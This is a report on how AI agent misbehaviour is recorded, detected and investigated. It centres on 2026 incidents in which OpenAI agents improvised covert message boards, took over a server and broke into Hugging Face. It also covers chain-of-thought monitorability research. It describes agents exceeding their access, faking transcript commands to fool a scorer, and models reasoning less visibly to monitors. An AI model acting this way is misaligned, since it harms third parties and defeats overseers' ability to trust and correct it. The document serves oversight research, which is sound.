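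Some records of what agents do may not exist. Chan and colleagues reported in 2024 that AI companies were offering business customers services without logs, and that Google's version kept logs for only 72 hours. Customers want this because logs can contain trade secrets or personal data. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers may leave no record with any AI company. A user can also build an agent from several companies' systems, and each company then sees only a part that looks unimportant.

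Divided ownership is less of a problem for a frontier developer's internal research agents, because the company can log everything they do on its own machines. It becomes a problem again once the agents reach machines that belong to someone else. The other three causes remain even when one company holds every record.

### Linking the records

Engineers at large websites faced a similar problem long before AI agents, because one click can start work on hundreds of computers. They solve it with distributed tracing. The first computer gives the request an identifier and includes that identifier in every further request it makes. Kovrr's *OTel Report 2026* (2026) explains that this identifier links the records of different services. Each service records its piece of the work, called a span, together with the span that requested it. An engineer can then collect the spans with the same identifier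 and reconstruct which service requested each piece of work.

A company can trace agents in the same way, as long as every agent and tool passes on the identifier. Tracing helps most with concurrency and divided ownership, because it links related events even when clocks disagree or different companies hold the records. The tools for ordinary software are mature, and OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source tracing project, has more than 12,000 contributors. Kovrr, which has a commercial interest in the subject, says the project's generative AI part is less mature.

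Tracing still can't show an agent's influence through an unofficial channel, because agents that improvise a message board won't usually attach identifiers to their posts. Engineers also designed tracing to find common faults. Google's engineers wrote in 2010 that the first version of their tracing system, Dapper, kept about one trace in 1,024. That is enough to find out why a popular website is slow. But if ten out of a million traces showed an agent doing something dangerous, a system sampling at that rate would have about a 1% chance of keeping any of them.

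Organisations may also link their records only when the law requires it. In 2012, the SEC required US exchanges and brokers to build a shared system for tracking each trading order from start to finish. Brokers began reporting to it in 2020, ten years after the Flash Crash.

Chan and colleagues propose identifiers for AI agents. An agent's request to a website could include a label showing that an AI made it, and possibly which one. The label could be linked to an "agent card" that lists the agent's user, developer, permissions, goals and test results. If a regulator received complaints about a scam, it could look up the agent involved and ask the company running it to investigate or shut it down. But an identifier doesn't show why the agent acted, and malicious users have reason to remove it or run an agent without one. Chan and colleagues suggest that cryptographic methods may be needed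 to prove where an agent came from.

Activity logs can supply more of the explanation by recording which tools an agent used and what it stored in its memory. The paper proposes more detailed logs for riskier uses. It also notes that some harms appear long after an agent has stopped running, so companies may have to keep logs for much longer than the agent exists. If a user starts a new agent with the old one's memory, investigators may need to treat the two as one. These measures make logs more useful, but they also give people more to read and make a leak or government abuse more harmful.

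### What privacy protection hides

Regulators often need only totals, such as how many agents make financial trades. Companies can publish these with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data is included. A parameter ε sets the strength of the protection. Including one person's data can make any published result at most e^ε times as likely as it would otherwise be. If each person changes a count by at most one, a standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of

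√2 / ε

With ε = 0.1, this is about 14. That hardly affects a count of 10,000 agents, but it makes a count of ten useless. The method is designed to hide rare cases, because a rare case might identify someone, and it unavoidably hides the dangerous ones too.

Chan and colleagues therefore suggest different levels of access. Most observers might receive only totals, while an investigator with a compelling reason could request identifiable logs, perhaps after approval from an independent third party. Precedents include the CFTC's collection of identifying information about traders above a certain size.

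### Can anyone trust the reviewers and the records?

AI can do much of the reading. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that developers typically use one frontier AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. This makes it possible to check every transcript and look for connections between them. Evaluators do similar work after a test. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI reports that profiling its agents' activity helped it guard against problems that would have undermined its claims about models. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from AISI, its US counterpart, METR and four other organisations, offers a common procedure for such analysis.

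It is hard to know how much an AI reviewer misses. A company can count false alarms by having people check the flagged transcripts, but it can't count the bad ones that nobody flagged. At best, it can plant known examples or ask someone to try to evade the monitor. In 2026, METR announced the results of two such three-week exercises, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October. Both uncovered new vulnerabilities in the company's monitoring. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

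All of these methods assume that the records are accurate. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) says he thinks current AI systems are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, and that recent incidents were much easier to notice because the systems left significant evidence in logs and written reasoning. But monitoring helps against a hostile agent only if the agent can't interfere with it. He therefore recommends that companies treat everything an agent produces as untrusted, and protect the systems that record and display it as security-critical infrastructure.

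This is a sensible precaution even if hostile agents are rare. Engineers usually build logging tools to find faults in software that doesn't hide them. If an agent can change its own record, every later audit becomes less reliable, including audits of agents it worked with. Even an accurate log doesn't help a reviewer if the display shows it inaccurately.

Tamper-evident logs offer some protection. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code, and even a small change to the data produces a different code. Each log entry can include a hash that also depends on the one before:

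hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

If someone alters an early entry, every later hash changes. An outside evaluator who keeps only the latest hash can therefore detect changes to the earlier log, whether an agent or the company made them. This works even if the company first shows the evaluator the log after an incident. But the hashes can't restore deleted entries, and they don't show that the log was complete or true when the computer wrote it.

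### Do the operators understand the work?

People can have a perfect record of an agent's work and never read it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that this is already happening at frontier developers. It quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." It also notes that when Claude "leads" a task in Anthropic's index, the human supervisor can approve the result without understanding it.

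They studied merged pull requests (proposed changes that a project has accepted) in public software projects on GitHub, comparing early 2024 with the nine months up to June 2026. Regular contributors submitted 183% more code at the median by the end. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with detected AI use, and to 46% for the others. People still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without detected AI use. For accounts that submitted hundreds of changes through automation, the share reviewed fell below 30%, or to about 40% among projects active throughout the study.

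The decline in comments may be due more to the volume of code than to careless reviewers. An increase of 183% means 2.83 times as much code. If people wrote as many comments as before, the rate per line would fall to 1/2.83, or 35%, of its earlier level, which is close to what Bodkin and colleagues found for AI-assisted changes. The comparison is rough because the groups and averages differ, but it suggests that reviewers may have been giving the same total attention to nearly three times as much code. Comments are also only a proxy for understanding, and public projects may differ from research inside a frontier developer.

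The paper's proposed remedy is a comprehension audit, which resembles the oral defence of a thesis. Auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and study it before they tell the people responsible. They then call a meeting at short notice, which lasts perhaps 90 minutes. The researchers have to explain what they did, why they did it and how it could fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to produce answers. Every important aspect must have been understood by at least one person when the team accepted the work. Nobody has to explain the model's behaviour beyond what is generally known in the field.

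The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work, including for internal use, until someone gains the missing understanding. A team that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Individual researchers are not punished, partly so that they have less reason to hide what they don't know.

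The number of audits depends on how common the problem is. If a share p of all projects would fail and auditors choose n of them at random, then

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of projects that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits a quarter a modest number. That many would almost certainly reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but would give only a rough estimate of its extent. If 4 of the 17 failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 50%.

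No company has tried comprehension audits, so nobody knows how consistently auditors would grade them or how much the audits would slow research. The auditors would need to be as expert as the researchers, know the company's methods and not depend on its goodwill, and few people meet all three requirements. Competition would also tempt companies to lower the standard. The paper recommends a pilot without binding consequences, which seems a reasonable way to find out whether the idea works.

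Even strict audits would test only whether people understand the work they accepted. If an agent completes an experiment and also does something nobody asked for, its supervisors could explain the experiment perfectly without knowing about the unrequested action.

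## Who noticed the agent incidents of 2026, and when?

Hugging Face noticed the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and its monitoring software had raised alarms about related behaviour weeks earlier. The year's other incidents are less well documented, but in most cases the public learned what had happened only months later.

### The warnings that OpenAI missed

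OpenAI ran its agents in separate, closed environments, but many of them downloaded software from the same internal server. On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this and began to leave their own, which turned the server into an unsanctioned message board. By May 26, agents had used the server to reach the internet. OpenAI says one of its teams saw some of this around that time.

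On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the scanning to a run of ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit weaknesses in software, and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On July 5, after heavy agent activity had crashed the server, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline and rebuilt it. The company resumed its cyber tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

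Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI noticed the June alert but failed to act on it. The software worked, and people looked into the alert within a day. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company mistook the scanning for part of the test, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). This would be an easy mistake to make, because in a hacking test an agent can set off the same alarm by doing its task as by attacking the company's own network.

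### How Hugging Face found out first

The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday, July 11. The company's security software, which uses language models to separate real threats from routine noise, flagged the intrusion, and staff cut off the agents' access on July 13. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16. By then the company had logged more than 17,000 actions and knew that an autonomous agent system was behind them.

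Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. It suspected that someone had either bypassed the safeguards of a commercial model or used an open-weight model without any. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber safeguards switched off. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, the first commercial models it used refused to read logs full of attack commands. It switched to an open-weight model on its own computers and finished in hours what it said would usually take days.

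OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged agents misusing accounts inside the company. On July 20, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same third-party account. Each company had part of the evidence, and they recognised that they were probably investigating the same attack only when they compared their findings. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out that OpenAI told the public on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

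OpenAI found the answer because of an alert about a later break-in to its own systems. If the agents had stopped on July 13, the company might not have investigated. Hugging Face might still have traced the attack to OpenAI from the server name.

### What investigators could reconstruct

Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices between July 29 and August 16. They received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' full reasoning. They traced each message to the agents that wrote and read it, which showed that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

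The transcripts also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers to ExploitGym in Hugging Face's datasets, but METR concluded that most wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, and many of the agents had such impossible tasks. They had already worked out how to generate the right answers but wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Hugging Face could see what the agents did in its systems, but it could not have learned why from its own logs.

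The investigators' understanding depended on which transcripts OpenAI gave them. At first they had about 285, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. For their third visit, OpenAI added 1,196, chosen because the agents had used the message board. The investigators then learned that "PHASEONE", which they had thought was a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many others.

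The investigators tested the final collection by picking 100 random messages and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts did not include the time of each action, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 exact times. Many transcripts also had gaps, partly because some agents' environments had reset and erased recent activity.

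In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, an agent falsified the record by appearing to run one command while running another. The agents had developed this trick to fool the scorer, and METR found only small, obvious tests of it. The 7% figure is probably too low, because the automated search missed several fakes that investigators found in other ways. A more careful fake would also have been harder to find.

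The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, although it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. In one case, an agent had given a harmful change to Hugging Face's code an innocent description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis didn't make clear that the agent had been malicious and deceptive. METR didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

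The outline of the attack is well supported because records from different companies' machines agree. METR's transcripts and Hugging Face's report both date the agents' loss of access to July 13. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from logs that the agents had left on an outside computing service, according to a passage the link blogger skybrian quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The details of what the agents intended are less certain because they depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of what other agents wrote.

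### How OpenAI explained the delay

OpenAI blamed a rare combination of impossible tasks, models trained to persist for a long time, and messages that drew agents away from their assignments. It said the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not understood in early July how significant the message board was. OpenAI was already using AI to monitor agents' written reasoning, but mainly when staff used the agents for coding, and less in research and testing.

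OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its methods after it knew what to look for. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody stopped the run on June 27. A new rule may therefore matter more than the better software. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

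Agents had been improvising message boards since May, though this exact combination may be "rare". In a letter published by Capitol Releases, a US senator cited an OpenAI employee who had told Time magazine that internally, "related incidents have been happening for a while". The senator also asked how the company had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents had posted on public websites over several weeks. Anyone could have come across these messages, but only someone who recognised them as the work of AI agents would have had a reason to report them.

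### How long each incident took to come out

OpenAI began publishing incidents under a new disclosure framework on September 17, starting with six cases (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). On September 25 it disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways (Associated Press, in Global News, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). In October it added four more cases involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

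On July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that went back to April. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* covers both companies' cases. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured tests and names Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. The timing suggests that Anthropic may have searched its old records because of what had happened at OpenAI.

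The table lists the incidents with usable dates. Numbers in brackets are days since the act, "by" marks the latest possible date, and a dash means there is no firm information.

| Incident | Act | First to notice | Developer knew | Affected party told | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | — | By July 30 (91–120) | — | July 30 (91–120) |
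| Google incident | May | — | By September | — | September (93–152) |
| OpenAI agents reach the internet through the shared server | May 26 | A team at OpenAI | About May 26, though not incident leaders | — | By August 26 (92) |
| OpenAI agents and Australia's Medicare portal | June 18 | — | By September 10 (84) | September 10 (84) | By November 16 (151) |
| OpenAI agents take control of the shared server | June 26 | OpenAI's monitoring tool, June 27 (1) | Full extent on July 5 (9) | OpenAI was the affected party | By August 26 (61) |
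| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 | Hugging Face, by July 13 (2) | July 20 (9) | Noticed by itself, told by OpenAI on July 20 (9) | July 16 (5) |
| OpenAI agent gets past internet controls in training | September 20 | OpenAI | By September 25 (5) | — | By September 25 (5) |

The Australian government waited 84 days for a report of what had happened on the portal for Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its own systems within two days. An organisation that can't detect an agent in its systems may therefore depend for months on the agent's developer to find and report the incident.

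In the four cases where it is clear who noticed first, an outsider did so only once. Four cases are too few to estimate how often outsiders notice before developers do. But in all four, the organisation that noticed first was watching its own machines or its own agents. OpenAI's alerts in June and July were about agents inside its network, and none of them showed what those agents were doing at Hugging Face. When agents leave a developer's network, the victim's security team may be best placed to observe them, but many potential victims have much weaker security than Hugging Face.

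### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Bonta's office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing. According to Infobae, the suit alleges that only 27 of these cases were public. If so, outsiders knew about roughly a third of the cases OpenAI knew about. Inc. Russia reports that the suit also alleges that OpenAI privately notified dozens of organisations and that most of these episodes had not become public. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

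The disclosed third may not resemble the rest, because companies have more reason to disclose a case when the victim has already spoken publicly or an agent has done obvious damage. A quiet intrusion into a poorly monitored website is less likely to appear in the table and would probably have taken longer to detect.

The delays are also biased downwards for recent incidents. In early December, an incident from September could be public only if it had come to light within about three months. Anthropic's April breaches took at least that long, so outsiders might not yet know about a similar incident in September. The five-day delay for the September 20 incident is therefore only weak evidence that developers have become faster.

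A company that searches its records thoroughly will also report more incidents than one that doesn't. OpenAI has reviewed millions of past runs since July, so its long list of incidents does not show that its agents behave worse than its competitors'. In August, METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. Though preliminary, this result is more informative than silence from a company that never looked.

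Ecologists deal with a similar problem when they count animals they can't all see, and their method could help here. If a company finds a incidents, outsiders independently find b, and c incidents are on both lists, then the total number is approximately

N = a × b / c

For example, if the company had found 80 incidents and outsiders 10, with 8 on both lists, the estimated total would be 100. The real number would probably be higher, because both groups are more likely to notice conspicuous incidents, which makes the overlap too large. Outsiders would need the company's full list to make even this rough estimate, and OpenAI has not published one.

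### Who should investigate?

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's announcement, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would ask what happened, including which models were involved, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also ask about the causes, such as whether particular training had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, but that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

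METR's work at OpenAI was of the narrower kind. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which resembled those in the proposal. The seven questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse, or how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI also chose the period covered, June 26 to July 13, which left out the first message boards in May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on July 19. METR could not question the main model because OpenAI had shut it down. According to the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where noted. However, OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

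OpenAI's own investigation and response were also outside the agreed scope, so the public has good independent evidence about what the agents did but has to rely mostly on OpenAI for when its staff found out. METR also disclosed a conflict that any invited investigator faces. It wrote that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although it stood by its conclusions.

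In September, Fortune (2026) cited Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. The article called for a regulator that could compel companies to hand over evidence. Air-crash investigators can also use flight recorders with a standard format, whereas METR had to work out for itself when each agent had acted.

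Officials have begun to ask some of the missing questions. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and its response, with answers due on October 1, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate on September 30, and Bonta issued an investigative demand the same day. According to Infobae, Bonta says OpenAI replied with a 14-page letter about facts that were already public and provided none of the documents he had requested. By mid-November, Bonta's office had apparently obtained less from OpenAI through its legal powers than three researchers had seen by invitation in six days. A court could still order the company to produce more.

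## Does a model's written reasoning show what it is doing?

Hugging Face's logs recorded what OpenAI's agents did, but METR learned why by reading the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked. Such explanations are only as reliable as the written reasoning. So far, that reasoning has been very informative when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing it out. But models need written reasoning for fewer tasks than they did a year ago, and in September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

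### Why a model has to write things down

Nearly all frontier models are Transformers, which process text through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the results of the layer below. At the top, the network adds one token to the text and starts again from the bottom. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a result can get from a high layer back to a low one only through the text the model writes.

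Suppose a network has 100 layers, and each layer can do one step of a calculation. The calculation has 1,000 steps, each of which depends on the one before. A single pass gets through at most 100 steps, so the model needs at least ten passes and has to write something down between them. This applies only to long chains of dependent steps, because a network can make many independent comparisons side by side in one pass without writing anything.

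The argument shows that some of the reasoning must be in the text, but not that people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues think people usually can, because models learn from human writing and mostly keep using words in their ordinary senses. But a private code would work just as well for the network. The text could also contain only the harmless part of the reasoning.

On easier tasks, a model may still write out its reasoning from habit. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, as opposed to a necessity. Monitoring that relies on this habit is less secure, because further training could change it without making the model less capable.

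The text can also show plainly what a model is doing. Companies train reasoning models mainly by rewarding correct final answers, which puts less pressure on the reasoning than on the answers to look good. Models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have written things like "Let's hack" before doing so.

### Faithful text and useful text

A chain of thought is faithful if it states the real causes of the model's answer. It is monitorable if a reader can use it to predict the behaviour they care about. In an invented example from METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), a model receives a hard mathematics problem and the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". It fails to solve the problem, then writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2. It adds 7 to 16 and answers 23. The text is unfaithful because there was no dream, but a reader can still tell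 that the model didn't get 23 by solving the problem.

A model's written reasoning can also leave things out harmlessly. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its reasoning is incomplete, but a reader who knows that fact can follow it. The researchers say monitoring fails if the relevant information is missing from the text, or if the reader can't understand it. Monitorability therefore depends on the reader as well as the model.

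Many tests of faithfulness add a hint to a question and count the reasoning as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer but the text doesn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that this confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. For some models, more than half of the flagged texts were faithful by other measures. A high rate of "unfaithfulness" on a hint test is therefore a poor estimate of how often a monitor would miss something.

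### What METR's clues showed

In a July 2025 position paper, Korbak and colleagues argued that monitoring models' written reasoning was promising but that the opportunity might not last. The roughly 40 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, AISI and METR. They left open how much of the readable reasoning people had seen was necessary for the models' tasks and how much was habit.

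METR's experiments, published in August, tried to separate clues that a model can use without written reasoning from clues that it can't. Anthropic had earlier given Claude questions it couldn't answer, along with clues to the answers, and found that the model often used a clue without mentioning it. Those clues were so simple that the model didn't need to reason about them in writing. METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and used mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are much harder to guess than multiple-choice answers. For each clue, it estimated the probability a model gave to the right answer when it had to respond immediately. If this was 1% or less, METR classed the clue as requiring written reasoning.

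METR examined 21,272 runs with clues of this difficult kind. The model plausibly failed both to mention the clue and to show the main steps of working it out in only three runs, and METR may have misclassified those. METR also asked OpenAI's o3 to judge, without seeing the clue, whether a model had used one. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used the clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the runs without a clue. It caught about 99% even when the clue was trivial and the model often didn't mention it.

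These results are encouraging, but the test favoured the monitor. The problems were too hard for the models, so a correct answer without a proper derivation was suspicious. Much real misbehaviour leaves no such sign. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably. A detector that wrongly flags 3.8% of harmless runs would raise 38,000 false alarms per million harmless runs.

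### How OpenAI scores monitorability

OpenAI's researchers built a broader set of tests, most of which Guan and colleagues released in April 2026. In each test, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. There are three types:

- In intervention tests, researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether it influenced the answer.
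- In process tests, a problem has only a few possible solutions, for example because it requires a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In outcome-property tests, the monitor has to predict something that researchers can check, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

The score combines the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of real cases that the monitor flags, with the true-negative rate (TNR), the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone:

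g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that flags everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. A monitor that flags nothing also scores 0, and one that gets 90% of each kind right scores 0.81.

Intervention tests need an extra step because nobody can tell whether a particular answer was due to the hint. Suppose that a model gives the hinted answer 20% of the time without the hint and 50% of the time with it. The hint then accounts for at least

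(0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 60%

of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags 60% or more of them gets the full TPR of 1, and one that flags 45% gets 0.45/0.6 = 0.75. For the TNR, as *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) sets out, researchers take the geometric mean of two rates: one for runs without the hint and one for runs in which the model saw the hint but didn't give the hinted answer. If these are 0.81 and 1, the TNR is 0.9 and the final score is 0.675. The scoring is generous, since the monitor could flag the right number of answers but the wrong ones.

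The score can also mislead when the hint has little effect. In an early version of one test, monitorability seemed to fall late in a training run. Guan and colleagues found that the intervention had almost stopped influencing the model, so the monitor was penalized for failing to detect an effect that was mostly absent. They now use 60% of the samples to check that an effect is real and the rest to calculate the score.

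OpenAI has generally found in its tests that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, and that monitors do substantially better when they see the reasoning than when they see only the actions. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5. At a 5% false-alarm rate, monitors caught 52% of the model's unauthorised side tasks without its reasoning and 80% with it. The post's summary gives the gain as more than 50 percentage points, but the gain from these figures is 28 points.

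Other researchers have found weaker results. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) reports that monitors caught far fewer cases when researchers nudged a model implicitly. Making the nudge explicit raised the detection rate by 46, 11 and 42 percentage points in three settings. In the setting with the 11-point rise, false alarms also increased, so g-mean², a score that reflects both detections and false alarms, hardly changed.

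*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) challenges METR's more hopeful result. Two small models sometimes gave a hinted answer only when they could reason in writing, and a monitor still missed the hint's influence in some of these cases. This is consistent with the point about layers, because the text must have contained something the model used, even if the monitor couldn't always recognise it.

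### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that models' reasoning was "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". Six months later, its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that monitorability had decreased substantially. For most lengths of text, a monitor that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. When OpenAI compared longer texts of similar length, the gap largely closed but remained in two of the tests. In those two, the intervention shifted Astra's answers while the text contained what looked like an independent reason for them. A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra's answers more often acknowledged the influence. Monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions still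 generally did worse on Astra.

OpenAI also measured controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%. A model that can reshape its reasoning on request might also do so without being asked. However, *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between controllability and monitorability varied with the kind of instruction and test. High controllability is a warning sign, but it doesn't by itself show that a monitor will fail.

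In adversarial tests, models have evaded monitors that read their reasoning. But OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task inside unrelated text, and concluded that the risk may be largely limited to tasks it can do without writing out its reasoning.

The forum essay *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this conclusion, arguing that a model could do most of a harmful task in harmless-looking text and leave out the one step that would show the task was harmful. How serious this is depends on how much a model can do in a single unwritten step.

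AISI measured something close to this, the models' 50% time horizons on mathematics problems without written reasoning. These were 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, more than eight times as long. AISI warned that Astra's figure may be too high if similar problems were in its training data. AISI didn't test whether Astra evades monitors.

The decrease makes other evidence about Astra harder to interpret. OpenAI reran 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra may have behaved better, or its misbehaviour may have been harder to detect. Weaker detection would explain the whole difference only if the monitor was less than half as likely to catch Astra's misbehaviour as Sol's. That seems unlikely for acts such as deleting someone's data, which are visible without the reasoning,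 but weaker detection might explain part of the difference.

### What makes reasoning harder to read

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative even when nobody intends it to. If a company rewards reasoning for being short or inoffensive, the model may learn to leave out information a monitor needs. Training aimed only at the answers can have a similar effect, because the same weights produce both. Korbak and colleagues describe a subtler risk. If staff read the reasoning to find and fix flaws in their training tasks, the cheating that remains after several training runs will tend to be the kind they couldn't see in the text.

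For the same reason, a company can't safely train a model to get a high monitorability score. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text includes all the reasoning needed to reach the answer). It advises against training on either score, since a model might learn to score well without being easier to monitor. However, *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* found that models can sometimes learn to reason more briefly without their reasoning becoming less faithful or harder to monitor.

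A company can also change the network so that it needs less text. Looped Transformers run some of their layers several times before they produce the next token. If the 100-layer network in the earlier example ran all its layers three times, it could do 300 dependent steps between tokens instead of 100. Astra uses this technique, and Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

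A model with an unusual design can be about as monitorable as a conventional one. Most language models write one token after another, but DiffusionGemma repeatedly refines many tokens at once. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found it about as monitorable as the ordinary Gemma model, even though DiffusionGemma wrote less.

Reasoning can become harder to read even while it is still in words. AISI found that Astra wrote its reasoning in a more compressed style than earlier models, with more unclear phrases. People could generally still understand it, but there was some preliminary evidence that it became less legible later in long tasks.

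Finally, more capable models can do more in a single pass, so they need fewer written steps. OpenAI found that Astra's greater control over its written reasoning was correlated with its ability to work without it. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text, and quite confident that the network's design had not caused the increase in control. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that greater capability can't be the whole explanation. It estimates that Astra's general capabilities would predict a time horizon of 5 to 9 minutes without written reasoning, not 30.

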